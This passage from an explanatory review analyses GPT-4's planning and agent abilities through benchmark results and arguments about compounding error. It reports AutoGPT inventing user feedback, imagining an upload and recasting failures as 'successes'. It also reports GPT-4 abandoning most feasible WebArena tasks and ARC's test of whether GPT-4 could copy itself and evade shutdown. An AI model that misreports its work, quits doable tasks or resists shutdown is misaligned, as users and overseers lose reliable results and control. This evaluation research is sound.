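But the line was only a few words long, and almost any word could follow any other without making the ending impossible. In Blocksworld, by contrast, one illegal move invalidates the whole plan. The experiment did not show the model trying a line, finding that it failed and going back, and it provides little evidence about plans with hundreds of dependent steps. The model was also newer than GPT-4, whose internals outsiders could not examine.

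### Compounding error

LeCun's best-known argument is that long answers are almost certain to go wrong. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent and a wrong answer never becomes right again, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, a 100-token answer has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of being correct. LeCun concluded that the problem cannot be fixed without a major redesign, and repeated in September 2025 that auto-regressive LLMs are "doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

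The arithmetic is correct, so the dispute is about the assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists these as a constant error rate, independent errors and no recovery. The last matters most, because a model that writes "wait, that's wrong" and corrects itself has returned to the set of correct answers after leaving it.

Miranda proposes comparing LeCun's formula with a model in which a system moves between being on track and off track. If it goes off track with probability e at each step and returns with probability r, its chance of being on track after n steps is

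r/(e + r) + [e/(e + r)] × (1 − e − r)ⁿ.

The table uses an error rate of 1% per step.

| Steps | No recovery | 1% chance of recovery per step | 20% chance of recovery per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 90.9% | 95.7% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 56.6% | 95.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 50.0% | 95.2% |

If a model has any chance of recovering from its errors, its probability of success levels off as a task gets longer instead of falling to zero. With a 20% chance of recovery at each step, a task of 1,000 steps is hardly riskier than one of ten. Formal mathematics allows such recovery because a proof checker rejects an invalid step and the model can try again.

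Some mistakes are permanent, however, such as deleting the only copy of a file. If one error in ten is permanent, the chance of avoiding all permanent errors over n steps, at the same 1% error rate, is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 37% after 1,000 steps. The chance of success still decays exponentially, but ten times more slowly than if every error were permanent. An agent also has to notice an error before it can correct it.

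Errors aren't independent either, which can raise or lower the chance that a long answer is correct. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that only key tokens, such as facts and logical connectives, matter much. They cite an estimate that about 9% of tokens depend strongly on distant context. If only 90 tokens in a 1,000-token answer could ruin it, each with a 1% chance, the answer would be correct 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if all 1,000 could. But a fixed share of key tokens still gives exponential decay. To avoid that, Arbuzov's team has to assume that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text, and it has not measured this.

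One mistake can lead to more. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) suggests that a model that has written something wrong may carry on as it would continue a text full of errors. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) roughly models the chance of failure at step t as q(1 + c)^(t−1), where q is the chance at the first step and c measures the influence of earlier errors. With made-up values of 1% for q and 0.02 for c, the chance of failure at step 100 is 7%. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on some repetitive tasks collapsed at lengths of about 10 to 300 items, faster than independent errors would explain.

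LeCun's formula is therefore a poor basis for saying that long tasks are impossible, but it does describe why they are hard: errors can accumulate over many steps. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun has conceded that treating errors as independent is a strong assumption. Researchers have to measure how reliably a system can detect and correct its mistakes on actual tasks.

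### Missing examples of failure and repair

A model can learn to repair mistakes only if something in its training shows how. Published text mostly records finished work. A cookbook leaves out the failed attempts at a recipe, and a scientific paper rarely describes abandoned experiments. Such text contains many good plans but few bad ones with their corrections, so a model trained on it has had little training in what to do when its own plan goes wrong.

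Kambhampati and colleagues make a version of this argument about self-criticism. They see no reason to expect a model's criticisms to be even roughly relevant unless it has trained on "corrections data" as well as correct data. They cite a test on graph colouring, a puzzle in which linked points must have different colours. GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions than at producing them. Asking it to criticize and revise its own answers made the results worse, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and ended with a wrong one.

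The shortage is worse for some kinds of text than for others. A participant in the LessWrong discussion noted that the web has many small grammatical slips followed by normal sentences, so models can learn to carry on correctly after one. The participant expected models to have more trouble where people think in private, as when writing scientific papers. Programming is somewhere in between, since help forums and bug reports preserve many failed attempts along with their fixes. That may be one reason Coscientist, the chemistry agent built around GPT-4, could repair its robot program after reading the manual.

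This argument is the most plausible of the six as an account of what GPT-4 lacked, but it applies only to learning from existing text. Developers can also let a model attempt problems, score the results and use reinforcement learning to strengthen whatever led to success, including going back to fix an error. The model then learns from its own failures, so it doesn't need written examples of failure. This method requires a fast and reliable way to score attempts, which proof checkers and automatic tests provide for mathematics and code. Developers have nothing comparable for scoring the choice of a research question.

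## How GPT-4 did on planning tests, 2023 to 2024

Researchers in automated planning already had software that checks a plan step by step, so they could measure how often GPT-4's plans worked. Arguments about what language models can do in principle had left this question open.

### One problem in three wordings

Four blocks stand on a table in two piles, red on blue and yellow on orange. The goal is to put orange on red. A hand that holds one block at a time can pick up a block from the table, unstack a block from another, put down the block it is holding, or stack that block on another. It can't take a block that has another on top, or stack anything on such a block.

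The shortest valid plan has four steps. The table gives it in ordinary words and in two disguises.

| Step | Ordinary words | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack yellow from orange | Feast d from c | xptxjrdkbi3pqsqr d from c |
| 2 | Put down yellow | Succumb d | 9big8ruzarkkquyu d |
| 3 | Pick up orange | Attack c | 1jpkithdyjmlikck c |
| 4 | Stack orange on red | Overcome c from a | 2ijg9q8swj2shjel c from a |

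A plan that only picks up orange and stacks it on red fails because yellow is still on top of orange, which makes the first step illegal. It fails even though those moves would produce the right pile. A plan with unnecessary steps can still succeed. GPT-4's plan for the ordinary version took six steps because it needlessly moved red to the table, and it counted as a success.

In the version with misleading words, a solver may "attack" an object only if "province object", "planet object" and "harmony" are all true. These mean that the block is clear, the block is on the table and the hand is empty. The goal becomes "object c craves object a". A conventional planning program treats all three versions as the same problem. Drew McDermott introduced such disguises to the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs would work on any puzzle.

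GPT-4 failed both disguised versions of this problem. Its prompt included a solved example with the same four actions in the same order as the right answer, so it only had to choose the right blocks. Translated into ordinary words, its answer to the random-string version was to unstack the red block, put it down, pick up the yellow block and stack it on the orange block, where it had started.

### Scores from GPT-3 to GPT-4

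*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark of about 26,250 prompts built from problems like this. Its eight kinds of task include producing a plan, finding an optimal one, predicting a plan's outcome and replanning after an unexpected change.

Valmeekam and colleagues mainly tested whether GPT-3 and GPT-4 could produce plans. They generated 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, and 200 problems in Logistics, a puzzle about delivering packages by truck and plane. Every prompt included the rules. Some also included a solved example, and others included an example with a chain of thought that listed the state before and after each action. A program called VAL checked whether every step was legal and the plan reached the goal. Each model had one attempt per problem.

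| Problems and prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, no example | – | 1.3% | 35.0% |
| Blocksworld, one example | 1.0% | 6.2% | 34.3% |
| Blocksworld, chain of thought | – | – | 35.7% |
| Misleading words, no example | – | 0% | 0.2% |
| Misleading words, one example | 0% | 0% | 4.3% |
| Misleading words, chain of thought | – | – | 9.0% |
| Random strings, no example | – | 0% | 0% |
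| Random strings, one example | 0.2% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Logistics, no example | – | 0.5% | 7.5% |
| Logistics, one example | – | 0.5% | 14.0% |

GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3 on ordinary Blocksworld problems. Further training on 1,000 solved problems also improved GPT-3, which then solved 20%. But of 50 people given one ordinary problem each, 39 (78%) produced a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible.

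Many of GPT-4's failed plans had more than small errors. When the team rechecked its plans under much more lenient rules, which ignored the conditions for each action and let facts stay true after an action should have ended them, about 39% still did not reach the goal. GPT-4 also was not reliably better at problems with short solutions than at those with longer ones, although one would expect it to be if small errors were adding up.

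Kambhampati and colleagues repeated the tests on models released up to mid-2024. Over a year, models had improved on ordinary Blocksworld problems but not on those with misleading words. With no example, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus solved 59% of the ordinary problems and none of the 600 with misleading words. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 36% of the ordinary problems and none of the others.

### What the fall under disguise shows

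GPT-4's score fell sharply when only the names changed. A system that plans from the stated rules doesn't need to know what the names mean, so Valmeekam's team concluded that GPT-4's successes came from matching patterns in familiar text, which Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval. The result shows that GPT-4 depended heavily on familiar names, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-4 wasn't planning, because the new names also make the task harder to follow.

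Solving the misleading version requires keeping track of nine labels, such as "attack" and "harmony", whose usual meanings are distracting. People scored 78% on the ordinary version, but the team didn't test them on the misleading one, so nobody knows how much lower their score would have been.

GPT-4's written reasoning gives this objection some support. In the chain-of-thought version of the four-block problem, it began by "attacking" object d, which means picking up yellow from the table. It justified this by stating that "planet object d" was true, although the list of facts it had just copied out didn't include that. It got this fact wrong before it had to work out which sequence of actions would succeed. Writing out the states also helped GPT-4 more on problems with misleading words than on ordinary ones, raising its score on the misleading ones from 4% to 9%. But it still failed 91%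 of those problems, and a system that misreads the situation this easily can't plan reliably, whatever the cause.

The format of a problem affected GPT-4's score even when the names kept their meaning. When Valmeekam's team rewrote the ordinary problems in PDDL, the formal language that planning programs use, GPT-4's score with no example fell from 35% to 18%.

GPT-4 was also less accurate on unfamiliar problems in tasks that need no planning. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested it on eleven simple tasks, most of which a fixed procedure can solve. When decoding a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, GPT-4 got 51% of messages right if the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% if it was an improbable string of words. When reversing a list of words, it scored 97% if the answer was an ordinary sentence and 53% if it was improbable.

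The task itself could also be common or rare. Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so this formula appears often on the web. GPT-4 applied it to 328 and correctly got 622.4. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

McCoy's team explains the effect of common answers with Bayes' rule. The probability of an answer given a question is proportional to

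P(question | answer) × P(answer),

where P(answer) is how common the answer is in general. For a cipher, only one answer fits the question, so P(answer) shouldn't matter. But suppose a model has learned the cipher imperfectly, and gives P(question | answer) a value of 0.9 for the right sentence and 0.01 for a wrong one. If the wrong sentence is a thousand times more common, it comes out about eleven times more probable than the right one. This may be how GPT-4, decoding a rarer cipher, turned "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

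McCoy and colleagues claim only that rare tasks and answers are harder for language models, not impossible. They also used simple prompts, and they noticed that the chat version of GPT-4 was much better at reversing words. Their results suggest that GPT-4's performance would drop sharply on almost any task if the task were disguised, so the drop on Blocksworld is better evidence of its reliance on familiar text than of a problem with planning in particular. That reliance is still a serious weakness for anyone who wants to use a model on new problems.

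### The planning failures in "Sparks"

Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft had access to an early version of GPT-4 before its release. Their paper, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), argued that the model could be seen as an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence, but also reported that it planned badly.

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" based its case on the breadth of GPT-4's abilities. GPT-4 did well in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and psychology without special prompting, and it could combine skills in ways its training data was unlikely to contain. For example, the researchers asked it how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable pile. GPT-4 suggested arranging the eggs in a three-by-three square on the book and laying the laptop on top of them. The plan is sensible, and GPT-3 had done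 much worse on such questions about everyday objects. But it is a single example, and no software checked its steps as VAL checked the Blocksworld plans. Kambhampati and colleagues complained that the early excitement was based on such anecdotes.

Microsoft's "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" has a section on the limits of predicting one word at a time, including failures to plan in arithmetic and writing. When asked for 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, GPT-4 answered 88 instead of 92. It got 58% of such single-digit problems right when it answered directly, but did far better when it wrote out the steps.

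Writing out steps doesn't help with every failure. Bubeck's team asked GPT-4 for a short poem whose last line repeats the words of the first in reverse order. It opened with "I heard his voice across the crowd", so its last line had to be "Crowd the across voice his heard I". To do this well, a writer has to choose the first line with the last one in mind, or go back and change it. The team concluded that GPT-4 was better at tasks it could complete bit by bit than at tasks where one idea has to come first and shape the rest. This is compatible with the Blocksworld results, since a model can attempt a wide range of tasks and still fail at those that need many dependent steps.

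### Multiplication and logic puzzles of increasing size

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) measured how accuracy falls as problems of the same kind get larger. On the multiplication task, GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time but two four-digit numbers only 4%, according to a summary of the work for the Allen Institute for AI (Dziri, *Faith and fate*, 2023).

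Compounding errors alone don't easily explain such a steep fall. Long multiplication needs 9 single-digit products for two three-digit numbers and 16 for two four-digit numbers. If errors came only from these products, and each had the same independent chance of being wrong, 59% accuracy on three-digit numbers would imply 0.59^(16/9), or about 39%, on four-digit numbers. GPT-4 had to answer these problems without written working, so the limit on computation per token is one possible reason for the rest of the fall. Giving it examples with written working raised its score on three-digit numbers to 92%, but accuracy on the largest problems stayed close to zero.

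The logic puzzles describe a row of houses whose occupants differ in several ways. In one with three houses, the clues are:

- Arnold lives in the third house.
- Eric loves basketball and owns the Toyota.
- The Toyota's owner lives directly to the left of the Ford's owner.
- The Ford's owner loves tennis.
- The tennis lover and the football lover are neighbours.

In a logic-grid puzzle, the solver uses clues to work out who lives in each house and what they own or like. In one three-house example, putting Eric in the second house would force the Ford and the tennis lover into the third and the football lover into the first. The clues require those two houses to be neighbours, so Eric must live in the first house. A puzzle with K houses and M attributes has (K!)^M possible arrangements, which is 216 for three houses and three attributes and about 25 billion for five of each. GPT-4's accuracy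 was high on the smallest puzzles but fell to nearly zero on the largest, and giving it solved examples without the working did not help.

To find out whether models merely lacked practice, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had practised, but failed on larger ones. Training it on written-out steps didn't fix this, nor did training it long after its scores had stopped improving. GPT-3 had evidently not learned a general method like long multiplication, which a child who has learned it can apply to longer numbers, if more slowly and with more slips.

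GPT-3 had learned some shortcuts for multiplication. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can get it right without working out the rest. When GPT-3 correctly answered problems of a size it hadn't practised, its written working contained at least one error 82% of the time. Models were also more likely to be right when the training data contained the same partial calculations.

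When GPT-4 and the trained GPT-3 wrote out their working, the early steps were nearly always correct, but the share of correct steps fell towards zero deeper into the problem. Most wrong values came from correct operations on earlier mistakes. Dziri's team proved that, under some assumptions, failure becomes almost certain as problems grow. If ε is the chance of an error at each step and the chance of returning to a correct value afterwards is at most c, the chance of failure on very long problems is at least 1 − c/(c + ε). The team assumes that c is tiny because models recover only by luck, so the proof sets no limit on a model that checks its work.

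### Adding a plan checker

Several groups tried to make up for GPT-4's weakness at planning without retraining it. Kambhampati's group proposed the LLM-Modulo framework, in which a language model proposes a plan and one or more outside programs check it. If it fails, the model gets a list of the errors and tries again. Only plans that pass are accepted, so an accepted plan is valid if the checkers are correct.

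Valmeekam and colleagues tested a simple feedback loop in which the program VAL checked GPT-4's plans. They used 50 Blocksworld and 50 Logistics problems that GPT-4 had failed, and allowed up to 15 rounds of feedback on each. GPT-4 then solved 82% of the Blocksworld problems and 70% of the Logistics ones, usually within a few rounds. If the Blocksworld problems were typical of its failures, the loop would raise its overall Blocksworld score from 34% to about 88%.

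When the problems used misleading words, GPT-4 solved only 5 of the 50. In the published sample conversation, it stopped after several attempts and answered that the four-block problem had no solution. The prompt may have made the problems harder, because one of its rules lists the same fact as both true and false after the "overcome" action.

In another conversation, on ordinary Blocksworld, GPT-4 had to turn a tower of four blocks into a new one with blue at the bottom, yellow on blue and red on yellow. By its fourth attempt it had correctly spread all the blocks on the table, but it then put red on yellow before moving yellow onto blue. VAL reported that yellow was no longer clear. In each of its next two plans, GPT-4 again put a block on yellow and then tried to pick yellow up. It could use the moves, and VAL identified the illegal one, but it had trouble working out that yellow had to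 go on blue before red went on yellow.

VAL only checks plans and can't suggest them, so GPT-4 must have contributed something. In the four-block problem at the start of this section, there are two legal moves at first and three at each later step. Someone choosing legal moves at random would find the four-step plan once in 54 tries on average, with a 24% chance of finding it within 15. GPT-4 did much better than that on problems it had already failed. Its drafts also helped a conventional planning program, which needed an average of 8.9 search steps to repair GPT-4's Blocksworld plans, compared with 15.8 when it started from nothing. The drafts saved no steps when the problems were described in misleading words.

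Kambhampati's group says that the model guesses and the checker makes the result reliable. The dispute is partly about words, since people also plan by thinking of something and checking whether it would work. The practical difference is that GPT-4 couldn't do the checking itself, as its poor record at verifying graph colourings had shown. People weren't a good substitute for VAL either. In another experiment, 33 of 48 people who saw GPT-4's suggestions produced a valid plan, compared with 39 of 49 who worked alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

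An outside checker also needs a complete and correct set of rules. Someone can write these in an afternoon for stacking blocks, but not for planning a wedding or a research project. Kambhampati's group suggests that language models could help draft the rules and people could correct them. A system that needs this preparation for every new kind of problem may be very useful, but it isn't planning on its own.

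### Teaching the model to search

*LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (Sel, Jia and Jin, 2025) reports similar results without a checker. In its method, AoT+, the prompt contains examples of searching for a plan. The researchers made each example by splicing together steps from one successful attempt and four failed ones, with random jumps between them, and always ended it with the steps that reach the goal. The examples also restate the arrangement of the blocks at intervals and label each arrangement, so the model can return to an earlier one without working it out again.

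GPT-4's Blocksworld scores with four kinds of prompt suggest that it needed both parts of the method.

| Prompt | Restates positions | Shows wrong turns | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved example | No | No | 34% |
| Chain of thought, from Valmeekam and colleagues | Yes | No | 36% |
| AoT, an earlier version of the method | No | Yes | 45% |
| AoT+ | Yes | Yes | 82% |

Two different teams ran these tests, so the comparison is rough. Still, being able to abandon a bad plan and keeping track of where the blocks are each help a model little without the other. AoT+ also raised GPT-4's score in Logistics from 14% to 80%. It barely helped the smallest model tested, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which went from 4% to 5% on Blocksworld.

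Sel and colleagues state that GPT-4 with AoT+ beats people, 82% to 78%. The human figure comes from only 50 people with one problem each, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 67% to 89%. Those people also saw only one solved example and were not taught how to search. It would be safer to say that GPT-4 with AoT+ did about as well as untrained people.

The claim that AoT+ matches or beats LLM-Modulo is also doubtful. The scores the team lists for GPT-4 with LLM-Modulo, 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics, are identical to those Valmeekam's team reported for problems GPT-4 had already failed. If they are the same figures, AoT+ should instead be compared with LLM-Modulo's scores over all problems. Those are roughly 88% in Blocksworld, which is higher than AoT+'s score, and about 74% in Logistics, which is lower.

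AoT+ comes closer than LLM-Modulo to planning by the model itself, because the examples don't contain the answer to the new problem and no program corrects GPT-4 while it works. However, GPT-4 was following a procedure that people had supplied, rather than one it adopted unprompted, and someone had to prepare new examples for each kind of puzzle. Later reasoning models learn to try, check and go back during training, and they do much better even on disguised problems. For GPT-4 with AoT+, the main results on planning puzzles cover only ordinary Blocksworld and Logistics, so they don't show whether it could still carry out the search if the names in the puzzles were changed.

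## GPT-4 as an agent, 2023 to 2024

Within weeks of GPT-4's release, programmers were trying to make it work on its own as an agent. Unlike a model solving a planning puzzle, an agent has to carry out its plan as well as write it, and it gets the result of each action only after taking it.

### The loop behind AutoGPT

Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4 came out. The project's page, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, described an experiment in which GPT-4 would "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set".

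AutoGPT is a scaffold of a few simple parts. The user gives the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. The program puts these into a prompt, along with a list of commands it can carry out, such as searching the web or saving a file. It then repeats a cycle:

1. The model writes down its thoughts, its reasoning, a plan and a criticism of its own work.
2. It names one command to run next.
3. The program runs the command, after asking the user for permission unless the user has waived this.
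4. The program adds the result to the prompt, and the cycle starts again.

BabyAGI, a similar program from the same spring, keeps a list of tasks and lets the model rewrite the list as it goes.

A reviewer for Tom's Hardware tried both programs, which used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the most successful session, the reviewer asked AutoGPT to build a three-page website for an invented web design firm called Geek-in-Chief Designs. AutoGPT was to write a home page, a contact page and a privacy policy stating that the firm collects no user data, save all three as files, and stop. The run took about 45 minutes and dozens of steps, and produced three web pages.

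The privacy policy said the firm might collect names, addresses and browsing behaviour, the opposite of what the reviewer had asked for. The home page praised a team of experienced developers who didn't exist. AutoGPT then moved on to uploading the pages to a web server, although it had no login details and apparently no command for transferring files. In its next message, it proposed to focus on its "successes" with the transfer.

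AutoGPT still had the reviewer's instruction about user data, because it was one of the agent's goals. Most privacy policies on the web describe what a company collects, and GPT-4 may have followed that familiar pattern instead of the instruction. The imaginary upload is a different kind of error. An agent like this gets information about the world only through text in its prompt, some of which it wrote itself. If it writes that it will upload a file and no error message follows, the prompt looks much as it would after a real upload. In another session, AutoGPT planned to test a tutorial on a group of users, and about ten seconds later it reported that it had improved the text using their feedback.

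Agents also got stuck. In *Auto-GPT*, Corin (2023) published a log of an agent meant to help with an investment portfolio. It warned itself not to rely too heavily on one source, found a *Forbes* article, then repeatedly tried to download it, even after Corin told it to look for mutual funds. On a second attempt it chose the command "do_nothing", and chose it again when Corin asked for shares worth buying. A failed command adds little to the prompt, so the model receives nearly the same text as before and tends to choose the same command. BabyAGI had a related problem. When the reviewer asked it for five tutorials, it wrote the first, replaced the whole list and started again at number one.

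AutoGPT prompted GPT-4 to write criticisms of its own work, but this did little to prevent these problems because GPT-4 was poor at checking its own answers.

### The test of GPT-4's autonomy before release

OpenAI had already arranged a more careful test by giving early versions of GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organization, before the model's release. ARC wanted to know whether the model, given a loop for running code and a small amount of money, could operate without human control, acquire more resources, set up copies of itself and avoid being shut down. ARC's researchers supervised the attempts. According to OpenAI's report on GPT-4, the model was ineffective at this. ARC published an update on 17 March 2023, three days after the release, according to METR, the organization that ARC's testing team later became.

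ARC had only an early version of GPT-4 and couldn't train it further for the task. The final version could handle longer prompts and was better at solving some problems. The early version's failure in a simple scaffold is decent evidence that GPT-4 wasn't dangerous in this way when it came out, but it doesn't show what a determined developer could have got it to do.

The same team soon published a fuller study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). The team built four simple agents from language models, including GPT-4, and gave them twelve tasks relevant to surviving and spreading without help. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on harder ones. The team expected that further training, even for unrelated purposes, could produce much more competent agents, and warned that the results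 gave little assurance about models trained with a hundred times as much effective computing power.

### Four tests with tasks to finish

Four benchmarks published between July and November 2023 used software to check the outcome of every attempt, so they could give a success rate, which anecdotes about AutoGPT can't. The table gives GPT-4's main reported score on each benchmark and shows three of AgentBench's eight parts separately.

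| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Find a short factual answer using the web, files and other tools | 15% | 92% |
| WebArena | Carry out a request on working copies of websites | 14.4% | 78.2% |
| AgentBench, household tasks | Move objects around a house described in text | 78.0% | – |
| AgentBench, operating system | Answer questions or change settings by typing commands | 42.4% | – |
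| AgentBench, lateral-thinking puzzles | Work out a hidden story from yes-or-no questions | 16.6% | – |
| SWE-bench | Fix a reported problem in a real software project | 1.3% | – |

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that are easy for people but tedious. One example is how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne, as listed on the US National Institutes of Health website. The person who wrote that question needed eight steps and eight minutes to find the answer. The questions are divided into three levels of difficulty, based roughly on how many steps and tools they require. GPT-4 with plugins, which gave it web access and other tools, correctly answered 30.3% of the easiest questions, 9.7% of the middle ones and none of the 75 hardest. People got 87% of the hardest questions right, taking about 18 minutes on average for each.

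The plugins score overstates what GPT-4 could do on its own, because a person chose suitable plugins for each question. AutoGPT, which chose its own tools, scored 14.4%, 0.4% and 0% on the three levels. Weighted by the number of questions, that is about 5% overall, hardly better than the 4% GPT-4 scored without tools. The human score is also slightly inflated, because Mialon's team kept a question only if at least one of two new annotators reached the original answer, which excluded the questions both annotators missed.

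For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a site for software projects and other websites, and wrote 812 tasks for them. One task is to ask on the forum whether the user needs a car in New York. Software then checks that the latest post is in the New York section and contains the right words. The human figure comes from five computer science students, who took 110 seconds per task on average, so GPT-4 was failing at tasks that took people about two minutes.

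One cause was an instruction in the prompt to stop if a task couldn't be done, which was there because some WebArena tasks are impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't list. GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the tasks that were possible. Removing the instruction raised its overall score from 11.7% to 14.4%, but cut its success at recognizing impossible tasks from 78% to 44%. GPT-4 was also inconsistent across similar tasks. Many WebArena tasks are versions of one template with a name or other detail changed, and GPT-4 succeeded on every version for only four of the 61 templates compared. Versions of the same template can differ in difficulty. For example, copying one software project to the user's account is much easier than copying every project that belongs to Facebook.

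*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu et al., 2023) tested 27 models in eight settings, and GPT-4 came first in six. In a typical household task, the agent has to put a pan on the dining table. It reads a description of the room, looks for the pan, picks it up and carries it over, one action per turn. Liu's team estimates that these tasks take about 35 turns, yet GPT-4 completed 78% of them. If the agent could not recover from mistakes, this would require a success rate of 0.78^(1/35), or 99.3%, on every turn.

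This suggests that the number of steps in a task doesn't alone explain why GPT-4 failed. A household simulation has few objects and actions, though, while a website can show hundreds of things to click. Across all the models, the most common reason for not finishing was that the agent ran out of turns or began repeating itself, which happened in 82.5% of attempts at the lateral-thinking puzzles.

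*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 problems that users had reported in twelve software projects and that programmers had since fixed. In one of them, Sphinx, a program that produces documentation, ignored a setting when formatting a section called "Other Parameters". A smaller model found the right function to change but made it behave as if the setting were always on, and an existing test caught the mistake.

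GPT-4 Turbo, a version from late 2023, fixed 1.3% of the problems. Only 27% of its proposed changes were in a form that software could apply, and fewer than one in twenty of those worked. But this didn't test GPT-4 as an agent, because a simple search program picked the files and the model had to write the whole repair in one go, without opening other files or running anything. The projects average 438,000 lines of code, and at one common setting the search program found none of the files that needed changing in almost half of the cases. When Jimenez's team gave GPT-4 just the relevant passages, its score rose to 3.4%.

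Mialon and colleagues contrasted GAIA with exams such as MMLU. GPT-4 beat non-specialists by about 52 percentage points on MMLU, but GPT-4 with plugins trailed non-specialists by 77 points on GAIA. An exam question supplies everything the candidate needs except knowledge and a short piece of reasoning. In GAIA and WebArena the reasoning is usually easier, but the agent has to find the information, keep track of what it has done and detect when a step has failed.

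### Voyager and Coscientist

GPT-4 achieved much more in two other projects from 2023. In *Voyager*, Guanzhi Wang, Yuqi Xie and colleagues had it play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make increasingly better tools from them. GPT-4 proposed its own next goal, such as making a stone pickaxe, and wrote a short program to achieve it. If the program failed, GPT-4 received the error messages and the state of the game and tried again. A second copy of GPT-4 judged whether the goal had been met, and the scaffold saved each working program in a library for later use.

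In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager collected 63 different kinds of item, 3.3 times as many as the best rival agent. It needed about 6 rounds on average to make its first wooden tool, while AutoGPT adapted to Minecraft needed 92. Both used GPT-4, so the difference came from the scaffold. Removing the step that checked whether Voyager had completed a task cut the number of items by 73%, and giving it goals in random order cut the number by 93%.

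Boiko and colleagues, whose chemistry agent Coscientist had repaired its own robot program, also had GPT-4 search published data for good reaction conditions. For up to 20 rounds, GPT-4 chose a set of conditions and was given the yield before choosing again. Its choices improved over the rounds.

| | Supplied by people and software | Done by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Voyager | Ready-made commands for moving, mining and crafting; the state of the game as text; storage for working programs; a rule for when to give up | Choosing goals, writing and correcting programs, judging success |
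| Coscientist | The goal, chemicals and robot; web search; the robot's manual; a safe place to run code | Choosing reagents, calculating amounts, writing and correcting the robot's program |

These successes at acting, seeing the result and adjusting show that GPT-4 could do more than produce a plausible first draft. However, both settings made adjusting unusually easy. A failed program produces an error message within seconds, and trying again takes little effort. AutoGPT's false privacy policy, by contrast, produced no error message. Minecraft and the Suzuki reaction are also among the most thoroughly documented subjects of their kind, so GPT-4 did not have to learn by trial that, for example, a stone pickaxe comes before an iron one.

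### Hobbled, unreliable or unable to plan

The best-known optimistic explanation of GPT-4's failures came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschool child and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He attributed these four years of progress to more computing power, better algorithms, and "unhobbling", or removing obstacles that keep a model from using abilities it already has. He estimated that computing power and algorithms each contributed about half an order of magnitude a year, for a combined factor of about ten a year, or 10,000 over four years. If the trend held, he argued, models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

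On this account, GPT-4 in 2023 was like an employee who has no computer, forgets everything overnight and must give the first answer that comes to mind. With tools, a long memory, time to think and training in using them, a chatbot would become more like a colleague.

Others thought GPT-4 lacked more basic abilities. Kambhampati's group held that language models can't plan or check plans by themselves, so a scaffold works only if something else does the checking. Zhou and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 couldn't explore actively or recover from failure. Mialon and colleagues emphasized reliability, pointing out that a person still has to watch a system that makes errors 1% of the time, but not one that makes none. METR later quantified GPT-4's reliability, estimating that it had an even chance of finishing tasks that take a human expert only about five minutes.

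The clearest test of the hobbling argument came from SWE-bench. In 2024 several of its creators built SWE-agent, a scaffold that lets a model search a project, edit files and run tests. With it, GPT-4 Turbo fixed 12.5% of the problems, compared with 1.3% in a single attempt. On an easier subset of 300 problems, it fixed 2.7% in a single attempt, 11% with an ordinary command line and 18% with SWE-agent's purpose-built commands. Much of the improvement therefore came from letting the model explore the project and try out changes, and the original SWE-bench score had badly understated what GPT-4 could do.

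Tools and a loop were necessary, but for most tasks they weren't enough. GPT-4 still failed seven times out of eight with a scaffold that experts had designed for the job. AutoGPT had tools, files to write to and as many turns as the user would pay for, but it did no better on GAIA's middle level than GPT-4 alone.

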